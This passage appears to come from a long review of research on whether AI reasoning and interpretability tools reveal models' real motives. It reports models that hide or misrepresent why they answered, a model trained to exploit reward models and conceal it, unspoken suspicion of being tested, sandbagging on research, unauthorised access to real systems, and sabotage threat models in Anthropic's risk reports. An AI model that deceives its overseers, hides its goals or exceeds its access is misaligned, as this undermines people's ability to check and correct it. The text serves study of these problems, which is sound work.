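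For their second argument, Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k answers swayed by the hint would mention it. For one model and the hint about a Stanford professor, this chance was close to 90 per cent with 16 answers. They took the increase with k as evidence that the model had left the hint out for lack of space.

But the chance of at least one mention rises with more attempts unless mentions never happen. If each answer had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, 16 answers would give 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89 per cent. A user normally sees one answer, which would omit the hint 87 per cent of the time. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the curve stayed almost flat for two other kinds of hint, which they think luck can't explain, but a disclosure rate close to zero would explain it. The language model used to detect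 mentions of the hint also had a precision of only 36 per cent, so most of the mentions it found were not real, and such errors accumulate over 16 attempts. Zaman and Srivastava confirmed the tests with dots and forgetting on texts that contained no words from the hint, but that check doesn't cover the repeated sampling.

Their third argument is the most interesting. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes Turpin and colleagues as having refuted a simple picture in which the question affects the answer only through the reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava measured how much of a hint's influence takes each route. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer when the model reads question x and reasoning c. Let x′ be the question with the hint, and c′ the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it. The two effects, averaged over questions, are:

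- direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)
- indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

The test for the indirect effect gives the model the original question without the hint, along with reasoning that the model wrote under the hint's influence but that never mentions the hint. With the professor hint, this reasoning raised the probability of the hinted answer for all three small models on every set of questions, so the text did influence the answer. This result is consistent with the hint making the model favour option A and write a one-sided argument for it, which then made the model more likely to choose A. Such a text would help cause the answer while hiding why the model argued for A.

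Barez and colleagues accept in their 2026 version that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable amount of it remains dangerous.

### Clues that the model has to work out

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, offers a different defence by comparing written reasoning to a scratchpad. A model can take in a hint such as "the answer is A" without writing anything, so there is no strong reason to expect the text to mention it. But if using a hint takes several steps, the model will probably have to write them down.

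METR tested this by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B difficult mathematics problems with clues to the answers. The answers were whole numbers, so that the models could not simply guess. METR used only problems that a model had got wrong in all ten attempts without a clue, so a correct answer had to come from the clue. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles, such as an email that gives the answer as four more than the solution to a riddle about a donkey eating pasta. METR measured how hard each clue was by how well a model could solve it without writing out any reasoning.

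The models were unreliable even on complex clues under the strict standard, which requires the text to acknowledge the clue. METR also used a relaxed standard, which a text can meet by showing every major step from the clue to the answer. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This passes the relaxed standard but fails the strict one, because the model invented a dream instead of acknowledging the clue. Among 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without writing out their reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard.

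METR then gave a second model the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the answer had come from a clue. The second model detected 99.3 per cent of the runs that used one and correctly cleared 96.2 per cent of those that didn't. It still detected about 99 per cent when the clue was trivial and the reasoning often failed to mention it. These rates are high, but most alarms would be false if clue use were rare. If one run in a thousand used a clue, only about one alarm in 40 would be correct.

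Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85 per cent of the time, so METR obtained these runs with an unusual prompt written to make the models use them. METR worried that the prompt might also have made the models mention the clues more often.

The experiment strongly supports the claim that written reasoning is informative when the model needs it. It doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful in the ordinary sense, and METR doesn't claim that it does. Written reasoning that attributes its starting point to a dream gives a false account of why the model answered as it did. It helps an investigator looking for suspicious steps, but it would mislead a user who believes it.

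### What developers could still measure

Hint tests work only if models follow hints, and newer models do so less often. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used the hints much less than earlier models, and in some settings hardly at all, which made the results less informative. Later in 2025, Anthropic wrote in the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it did "not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". The LessWrong post *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes that such tests have stopped working.

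A fall in the use of hints suggests that models have become more robust, but it doesn't show whether their reasoning has become more open. The rates of 25 and 39 per cent come from testing early-2025 models with simple hints, so they are a poor guide to what later models leave out. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls this the vanishing signal problem and proposes a test that doesn't depend on a model making mistakes.

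### Predicting the model's next answer

The proposed test measures simulatability, using pairs of similar questions. Suppose a model predicts that a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees the patient's details and the answer, and has to guess what the first model will say about another patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The normalised simulatability gain, or NSG, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

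NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Claude Opus 4.5, the predictors were right 74.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 81.4 per cent with them. The gain is 7.4 points out of a possible 26, so the NSG is about 28 per cent. An NSG of 100 per cent would mean perfect prediction, and a negative NSG would mean the explanations made prediction worse.

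The study used five predictors and covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Its 7,000 pairs of questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. Nearly all the pairs were drawn from real records, which avoids the odd inputs created by inserting random words. Every model's explanations helped the predictors. NSG ranged from 11.0 per cent for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5 per cent for a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. It rose steadily with size in the Qwen family but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models.

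Some bad failures don't show up in the averages. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. It sacrificed the men both times, which the principle it cited could not explain. Across the moral dilemmas, the average NSG was only 6.0 per cent, compared with 42.8 per cent on diabetes, and for one Gemma model it was −30.4 per cent.

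In the study, an explanation counts as highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. This happened in about 6 to 15 per cent of cases across the models. The label is a little too strong, because the count seems to include cases in which the predictors would have been wrong anyway. Some models also vary in their answers to the same question, which no explanation could predict. Even a predictor that always gave one Qwen model's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of only 77.8 per cent, though the model's explanations achieved less than half of that.

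### Is simulatability faithfulness?

The two can reasonably be treated as closely related. An explanation that correctly states the basis for a model's decisions should help people predict those decisions, and one that conceals it should eventually lead them to predict wrongly, as it did in the dilemma.

But the study's own control shows that much of the gain has another source. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer:

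| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The other model's explanations provided roughly 90 per cent of the benefit, even though it had no access to the process it was supposedly explaining. Its explanations might have happened to describe that process correctly because different models weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways. They might also have helped in a less relevant way, by correcting the predictors' tendency to expect the answer to change when it didn't. Predictors made this error too often without explanations, and reading one roughly halved the error for some of them.

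*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* emphasises the remaining difference of 1.7 to 4.3 points, which it attributes to privileged self-knowledge. The difference is statistically reliable and appears even for the Gemma models, which had no hidden reasoning to draw on. It is the study's best evidence that self-explanations carry information about the particular model that wrote them. But it is much smaller than the headline figures of 11 to 37 per cent, which are better read as measures of the explanations' usefulness.

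Another result, from the Qwen models, supports the same conclusion. Explanations written for the user improved prediction more than the chain of thought did, even though only the chain of thought could have been part of the calculation. The chain of thought was more than five times as long, so the predictors may have struggled to find the relevant parts. If so, the score depends on both how well a text is written and how accurate it is.

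A false explanation can also predict well. A model might judge the risk of cancer returning by the tumour's grade, while its explanation cites the tumour's size. If large tumours usually have a high grade, the explanation will predict correctly for most pairs of real patients and fail only where the usual link between size and grade doesn't hold. Using real records makes the questions natural but preserves the correlations that an experimenter would want to break. A true explanation can also fail to predict a model's other answers. In an example from earlier work by Chen and colleagues (2024), a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and correctly explains this by comparing their weights. To predict how the model will answer when asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer needs to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which the explanation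 doesn't give.

Simulatability is therefore a substitute for faithfulness, and whether it is a good one depends on what the user needs. A hospital that wants to predict a model's answers for ordinary patients could reasonably choose explanations by their NSG, provided it tested them on patients like its own. Sun would call that utility and distinguish it from faithfulness. Someone checking for a hidden bias needs more than simulatability, because an explanation that omits the bias will still predict the model's answers whenever the bias makes no difference.

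## Describing neurons and activations in words

A model's account of its own reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer, so some researchers use a second language model to describe the first one's neurons or activations. These descriptions are as easy to read as a chain of thought, but researchers still have to check whether they are accurate.

### Labels for neurons

In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write a label for each neuron in GPT-2 XL, such as "mentions of Canada", and scored the label by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's firing. This is a simulatability test applied to a neuron instead of a whole model. Researchers later scored descriptions of sparse autoencoders' latents in much the same way. Such labels often fit poorly, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) note in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*.

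A high score from OpenAI's method didn't guarantee that a label was faithful. Huang and colleagues (2023) tested labels in two ways. A neuron labelled "mentions of Canada" should fire on every mention of Canada and on nothing else. And if the model uses that neuron to represent Canada, swapping its activation should change what the model then writes about Canada. Even the most confident labels had high error rates and little or no causal force. OpenAI's score had measured how well a label predicts when a neuron fires, but not how the firing affects the model's output.

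### Turning an activation into text and back

In May 2026, Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al.), which presents a method for describing a whole activation instead of a single neuron. The method trains two copies of a language model together. One, the verbalizer, takes in an activation from the original model and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, has to reproduce the activation from those paragraphs alone.

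Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the training can't reward correct descriptions. It rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation. If h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one, the loss is the average squared distance between them:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to small reconstruction errors.

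Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the loss to the variance of the activations. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect copy would score 1. If the variance were 0.5 and the loss 0.15, the score would be 0.7. The autoencoders they evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Training two plain copies from the start doesn't work well, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. So the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They gave it text that broke off partway and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learned the reverse.

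This warm start alone typically explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance, about half of the final score. Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what goes on in a language model therefore shaped the descriptions before training on reconstruction began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

### Does a good reconstruction make the text true?

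A good score shows that the text contains enough information to rebuild most of the activation. This resembles sufficiency for rationales and has the same weakness, because the text may not mean what a reader thinks it means. The two copies could have developed a private code, as Jacovi and Goldberg feared with selectors and predictors. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

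A more serious problem is that the reconstructor consists of the early layers of the same language model. Given a description of what the input was about, it can produce roughly the activation that such an input would cause, so the description could score well without revealing anything about how the model interpreted the input. The descriptions sometimes quoted the input word for word, but they couldn't reproduce all of it because they were limited to about 500 tokens (words or word pieces) and the researchers trained on activations from longer texts.

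Descriptions also contain false claims about the input. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included the incorrect statement that the text referred to a particular source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. As in this example, the errors typically had the right theme but the wrong detail. A claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words.

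These errors are the best available evidence on whether better reconstruction makes descriptions more truthful, because anyone can check a claim about the input. During training, the reconstruction score roughly doubled from its level after the warm start, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same. Deleting true claims from the descriptions hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. False claims related to the topic also helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones, as one would expect, since a description that names the wrong Korean chronicle still indicates that the text is about Korean history. The loss therefore penalizes such mistakes only weakly.

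Claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to check, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to be more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the verbalizer could in principle infer more than the activation contains, and so describe structure that isn't there. A linear probe has less capacity to do that.

### Editing the description

Another way to test a description is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. In the description, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference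 between the resulting vectors to the model's activation.

The edit worked about half the time. When it was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house", but some lines were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This is some evidence that the model had planned its rhyme, but adding a vector for "mouse" might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse". In a more direct test, the researchers overwrote the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description, and Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. They suggest that the plan may matter most at another layer, may be spread over several positions, or may have been reconstructed badly. Overwriting worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, at the layer where earlier research had located the plan.

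Another of their experiments avoids the problem with "mouse". The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward did appear in the descriptions. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random vector had less effect. Since the edit did not insert the answer, this is better evidence that the description captured something the model used. But the behaviour was brittle, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

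### Searching for a hidden motive

Researchers can also judge the descriptions by whether they help an investigator. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the errors of reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, and to hide this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because its training data included a fictitious Oxford study in which reward models preferred such recipes. An AI auditor had to discover the motive behind dozens of odd habits like this one.

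According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time when it could use the descriptions but not the training data. Without the descriptions it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The descriptions clearly helped, and the evidence is good because the experimenters knew the right answer, but the auditor still failed most of the time.

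Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the result also depended on the layer, as descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the reward models behind them. When the auditor could search the texts from the model's first stage of training, it often found the fictitious study almost immediately, and the descriptions did not help further.

Nobody has planted a motive in an ordinary model, so there is no known answer to check the descriptions against. Anthropic still uses them in its audits before release, for instance to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs of such suspicion 16 per cent of the time, though Claude never expressed it. The figure was 26 per cent for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and below 1 per cent for ordinary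 conversations with users.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check these figures against what the model represented about its situation, so they made changes that should raise or lower its suspicion. The measured rate rose when they steered the model's activations towards being tested and fell when they steered them away. It fell or stayed the same when they made the test prompts more realistic. These results support using the figures to compare tests, but a rate of 20 per cent doesn't mean that the model suspected a test 20 per cent of the time.

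The method can produce both false positives and false negatives. The researchers flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, but both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the descriptions had probably reflected that topic. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the descriptions mentioned suspicion less often than the model's own written reasoning did. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long transcript, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

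### The Jacobian lens

On 6 July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* announced a simpler method, which lists single words and needs no second model to write them. Gurnee and colleagues call it the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They wanted to find the concepts a model could put into words, whether or not it does.

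For each layer, they calculate how a tiny change to the activation there would change the activations at the final layer, both at the same position in the text and at later ones. They average these effects over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂(final activation) / ∂(activation at this layer)

The result is one matrix per layer. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's usual last step, which turns a final activation into a score for every word or word piece:

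lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here norm rescales the vector and W is the model's table for converting it into scores. The highest-scoring words are those that h would tend to make the model output, now or later, in an average context. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies the last step directly, but it works less well in earlier layers.

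For one prompt, "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens listed "spider" at intermediate layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the values of the activation's components along the directions for "spider" and "ant", leaving everything else unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

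The swap could have worked merely because the direction for "spider" already contained some of the direction for "8". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers at various layers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then recalls its number of legs.

They also built representations of the intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied the same concept. They split each representation into a part made up of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when they held the lens part fixed.

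A high reconstruction score can't show that a natural language autoencoder's description of an activation includes what matters most to the model's behaviour. A description that explains 80 per cent of the activation's variance leaves out 20 per cent, and even a small fraction of the variance can determine the model's answer.

Like a probe, the lens can pick up a word that doesn't affect the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French". Asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish, even though "Spanish" had appeared in the lens about as often in that task as in the others.

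Gurnee and colleagues infer that the model uses these representations for reporting and flexible reasoning, but not for routine processing. They therefore don't claim that watching the lens would be enough to detect misaligned behaviour, since a habit reinforced enough in training might bypass it. The lens can name only concepts with single-token names. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two words that the reader has to put together. The researchers can't make sense of some of the lists it produces.

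### An invited review

Anthropic asked outside experts to comment and published their responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. One of the experts, Neel Nanda, leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and also posted his review on LessWrong. His team repeated the core experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and got similar results.

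Nanda had already suspected that models store intermediate results in some kind of working memory, and he became convinced of it. He found the most persuasive evidence in experiments that swapped one representation for another during multi-step reasoning. In one, the model had planned to end a line of verse with "fight". Swapping in "light" also changed the word before it, so "coming fight" became "morning light". In another, the model had to repeat or switch an earlier choice depending on whether the outcome had made it "happy" or "sad". Swapping the representations of "repeat" and "switch" reversed its choice between A and B. Nanda could not think of a good alternative explanation for this result.

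Nanda considered another explanation for how the model answers questions such as the capital of the country that makes champagne. The model might combine a general direction for Frenchness with one for capital cities, instead of working out "France" and then "Paris". If so, swapping the country and swapping the capital should work about equally well at the same layers. They did not in Anthropic's results, so Nanda thought this explanation unlikely. But on some prompts in his team's replication on Qwen, the two swaps did work about equally well.

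Nanda was more doubtful about experiments in which researchers remove the directions for words about being tested and then let the model write at length. Removing those directions may only stop the model from writing words like "fake", and what it writes affects what it does next. Its behaviour could therefore change even if the lens had found nothing about its unspoken suspicions.

He expects the lens to miss some important concepts and to produce "many false positives", either because the method is wrong or because people misread the results. Averaging over many prompts gives only a rough direction for each concept, and he thinks the resulting errors matter more when researchers intervene than when they only read the list. He recommends using the lens to suggest hypotheses and other methods to test them. He also notes that the lens finds the variables in a computation but reveals little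 about how the model calculates them.

According to Pranav Viswanath, a commenter on the work, Nanda was not "confident enough in NLAs" (natural language autoencoders) to be sure that they provided the correct ground truth for checking the lens in the case studies. Viswanath responded by injecting a chosen concept into an activation, so that the truth was known, and checking whether the autoencoder named it. It did, with no false positives in four kinds of control, including one with no injection. Viswanath notes that these cases are synthetic. An injected concept may be much easier to detect than a suspicion that arises while a model works, so the test only partly addresses Nanda's doubt.

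### Are neurons readable after all?

Methods like these became popular partly because individual neurons had seemed hard to understand. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had given up on neurons for bad reasons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped develop early methods of studying neurons at OpenAI, calls the essay a "working hypothesis".

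The standard view is that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron, which is called superposition. If so, researchers can learn very little about what a neuron does from the set of things it responds to, and they have to separate the concepts with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder. A famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that fired on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape common to both.

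He also blames the design of InceptionV1 for the confusing neurons in its later layers. Early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He reports that with later improvements in architecture, but the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. For language models, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main function when he counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

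If Cammarata is right, researchers could study the network's own parts and avoid the risk that a substitute, such as a transcoder, works differently from the model. But a neuron that is easy to interpret may still have a wrong label, as Huang and colleagues found.

Other evidence supports a more limited version of his argument. Some months before the essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons were as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, and they used neurons to trace circuits. Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire followed in November with a technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which presents neurons as sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely.

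In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so it needed about twenty times as many per token. An explanation of a single prediction could therefore get longer as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to describe.

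Also in November, Shone and Dunlap published a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme that examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's calculation. They used the Jacobian lens to read the neurons' outputs. One neuron in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters added "John" for two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention John, which illustrates how a label based only on firing can miss a neuron's function.

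Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's general view but does not confirm his 90 per cent figure, because a neuron could contribute different concepts in different contexts. They also found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, though those neurons mostly represent related concepts.

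*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons in practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. OpenAI's labels had failed these kinds of causal test, though successful steering shows what a neuron can do without fully showing what it normally does.

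The essay drew both praise and sharp criticism. Newsroom America (2026) reported that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that made the underlying problems no easier. That was a fair description, since the essay was presented as a hypothesis, but the November studies have since added measurements.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of what happens inside the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. It is unclear how anyone would measure such a percentage, but his objection would hold even if Cammarata's estimate were exactly right, because a label for every neuron doesn't explain how the neurons work together. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested still needed about 320 neurons per layer for every token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged.

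## Interpretability evidence in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic uses interpretability tools to audit its models before release, and it publishes documents arguing that the risk from those models is low. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives some weight to interpretability and to a model's written reasoning but doesn't treat either as sufficient.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a broad claim, for example that a model is very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. Nobody can test that directly, so the author divides it into narrower claims and supports each with evidence, such as test results. The author then argues that the evidence supports the narrow claims, and that together they support the broad one. Engineers have long written such cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. A case can fail even if all its evidence is accurate, because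 the evidence may not be enough to support the claims.

Much of the evidence about an AI model's goals is negative, in that researchers looked for something dangerous and found nothing. The value of that result depends on how likely they were to find a dangerous goal if the model had one. Suppose p is the probability, before the search, that the model has a hidden goal, and d is the chance that the search would detect it. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability after finding nothing is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd). With p at 5 per cent, the results are:

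| Chance that the search detects a hidden goal | Probability of a hidden goal after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 0.05% |

If a search detects only a fifth of hidden goals, finding none is weak evidence that a model has none, however many weeks the search takes. A safety case that reports a clean result therefore also needs an estimate of d, the fraction of hidden goals the search would detect.

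*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. In August 2026, it discovered that it had overlooked a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases and no others as serious.

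The known cases served as a rough check on the wider search. But a search that detects only 60 per cent of such cases would still find all four about 13 per cent of the time. The known cases may also have been the easiest to find.

### The four claims of February 2026

The sabotage chapter of Anthropic's risk report is structured like a safety case. Sabotage here means a model using its access to an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for instance by altering the results of safety research. The chapter is mainly about Claude Opus 4.6, which was then Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic rates the risk "very low but not negligible".

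The main worry is a coherent misaligned goal, one that the model pursues consistently across many situations and tries to conceal. Anthropic makes four claims:

- Its current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce such a goal.
- Its alignment assessment, which included simulated scenarios, interpretability and monitoring of early use, found no evidence of one.
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide one from that assessment.
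- Opus 4.6 has limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down and to carry out long plans, so it would struggle to do serious harm under Anthropic's safeguards.

The second claim would be true even if the assessment were useless, because a useless assessment also finds nothing. The third claim makes the clean result informative, so the estimate of d belongs there. Anthropic doesn't give a number but argues from several kinds of evidence, including the model's mistakes. Opus 4.6 sometimes got dates wrong or accidentally deleted files, even on coding tasks where Anthropic had worked hard to make it reliable. Such a model would probably also make mistakes if it had to hide a goal in thousands of monitored conversations.

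Anthropic separately considers context-dependent misalignment, in which a model has a dangerous goal that appears only in a narrow set of situations. The tests may never have covered those situations. Anthropic concedes that its case is weaker here and relies more on monitoring and security to limit the damage.

### How much weight interpretability carries

Anthropic takes some reassurance from a limited examination of the internals of earlier models. During the assessment of Opus 4.6, researchers also tried to suppress the internal signals that might lead the model to think it was being tested, and they ran most of the important tests with and without this change. Interpretability researchers then spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation, partly by hand and partly with semi-automated tools. The audit's methods included the descriptions of activations developed by Fraser-Taliente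 and colleagues.

Anthropic says its interpretability research can explain a wide range of phenomena but can't yet give a comprehensive account of a model's goals and reasoning. It compares this to neuroscience, which can't yet rule out that a person is lying. Anthropic therefore doesn't try to determine a model's goals and reasoning by studying the model's internals alone.

Anthropic thinks the researchers would likely, though not certainly, have found a coherent misaligned goal during the investigation if it was active in a broad variety of contexts. It doesn't think they were likely to find a context-dependent one that was inactive in the contexts they studied.

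This division makes sense given how the tools work. The weights behind a rare behaviour are always present in the network, but a tool that reads activations can show only what the network computes on the inputs it is given. If a goal becomes active only in unusual circumstances, researchers have to think of those circumstances before they can observe it with such a tool, which is also one of the main weaknesses of behavioural tests.

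The word "likely" is harder to quantify. If it means 70 per cent, a clean result would reduce an initial suspicion of 5 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose the word. An open-ended investigation also has no fixed pass mark, and the report doesn't specify which internal findings would have counted as evidence of a dangerous goal. The circuit-filing study described earlier also raises the question of whether a second team with the same model would have reached the same conclusion.

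These gaps matter less because the argument doesn't depend heavily on interpretability. Without the investigation, Anthropic could still rely on its experience with earlier models, its behavioural tests and its safeguards.

### What a model can leave out of its reasoning

Anthropic has "little confidence" that any leading model's reasoning text completely and accurately shows how the model reasons. It cites the hint experiments by Turpin and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, and accepts that monitoring the text is not generally a reliable way to detect harmful intentions.

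It makes the weaker claim that Opus 4.6 doesn't seem to reliably hide or misrepresent the step-by-step reasoning in its text. The model may leave out something important, but then it can't use the text to reason step by step about what it omitted. It would have to do that reasoning within its forward passes, the single runs through the network that each produce one token, which severely limits how sophisticated the reasoning can be.

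This is essentially METR's scratchpad argument applied to plans instead of clues. A model that can work out only two or three steps of a ten-step plan internally has to write down the others, even if it gives a false reason for the plan.

Anthropic's main evidence is a paraphrasing test like the one Lanham and colleagues used. Opus 4.6 solved mathematics problems just as well when a paraphrase replaced its reasoning, so on those problems it was not relying on a code hidden in the exact wording. Anthropic expects the result to extend to other subjects, because mathematics should be among the areas where extra hidden reasoning would help most.

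Opus 4.6 performs slightly better when researchers replace its reasoning with meaningless filler, such as "1 2 3" repeated, so it can do some useful calculation unrelated to the text. Anthropic argues that this is much less of a concern because the calculation has to happen almost entirely in parallel, without long chains of steps.

The weaker claim is plausible and easier to defend than faithfulness, because it concerns what the model can do without the text rather than whether the text is true. But it gives little protection against simple decisions, since a model can favour one answer over another without a long chain of reasoning, as the hint experiments showed.

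### Audits of models made to misbehave

The natural way to estimate a detection rate is to plant the thing being sought. Anthropic has deliberately trained or instructed models to be misaligned and then tested whether its audits would notice. The February report describes four such exercises, although its introduction to them counts three:

| Models audited | Auditor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A Haiku 3.5 model trained to be subtly misaligned and hard to catch | Human investigators | Found the behaviour and its cause |
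| Sonnet 3.5 models instructed to show odd behaviours | Automated behavioural audit | Found 7 of 10 |
| Four Sonnet 4 models that became misaligned in realistic training | Automated behavioural audit, then a brief human review | Rated all four worse than their comparison models |
| Three Sonnet 4.5 models trained to sabotage Anthropic, but not to hide it | A person with an automated auditor | Identified all three and cleared two harmless models |

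One of the three failures in the second exercise was relevant to the risks in the report. The model had been passively holding back on research, which is easy to mistake for ordinary weakness at the task. In the third exercise, the brief review also found concerning behaviour in all four comparison models, though to a lesser degree. Anthropic attributes this to how it had trained them.

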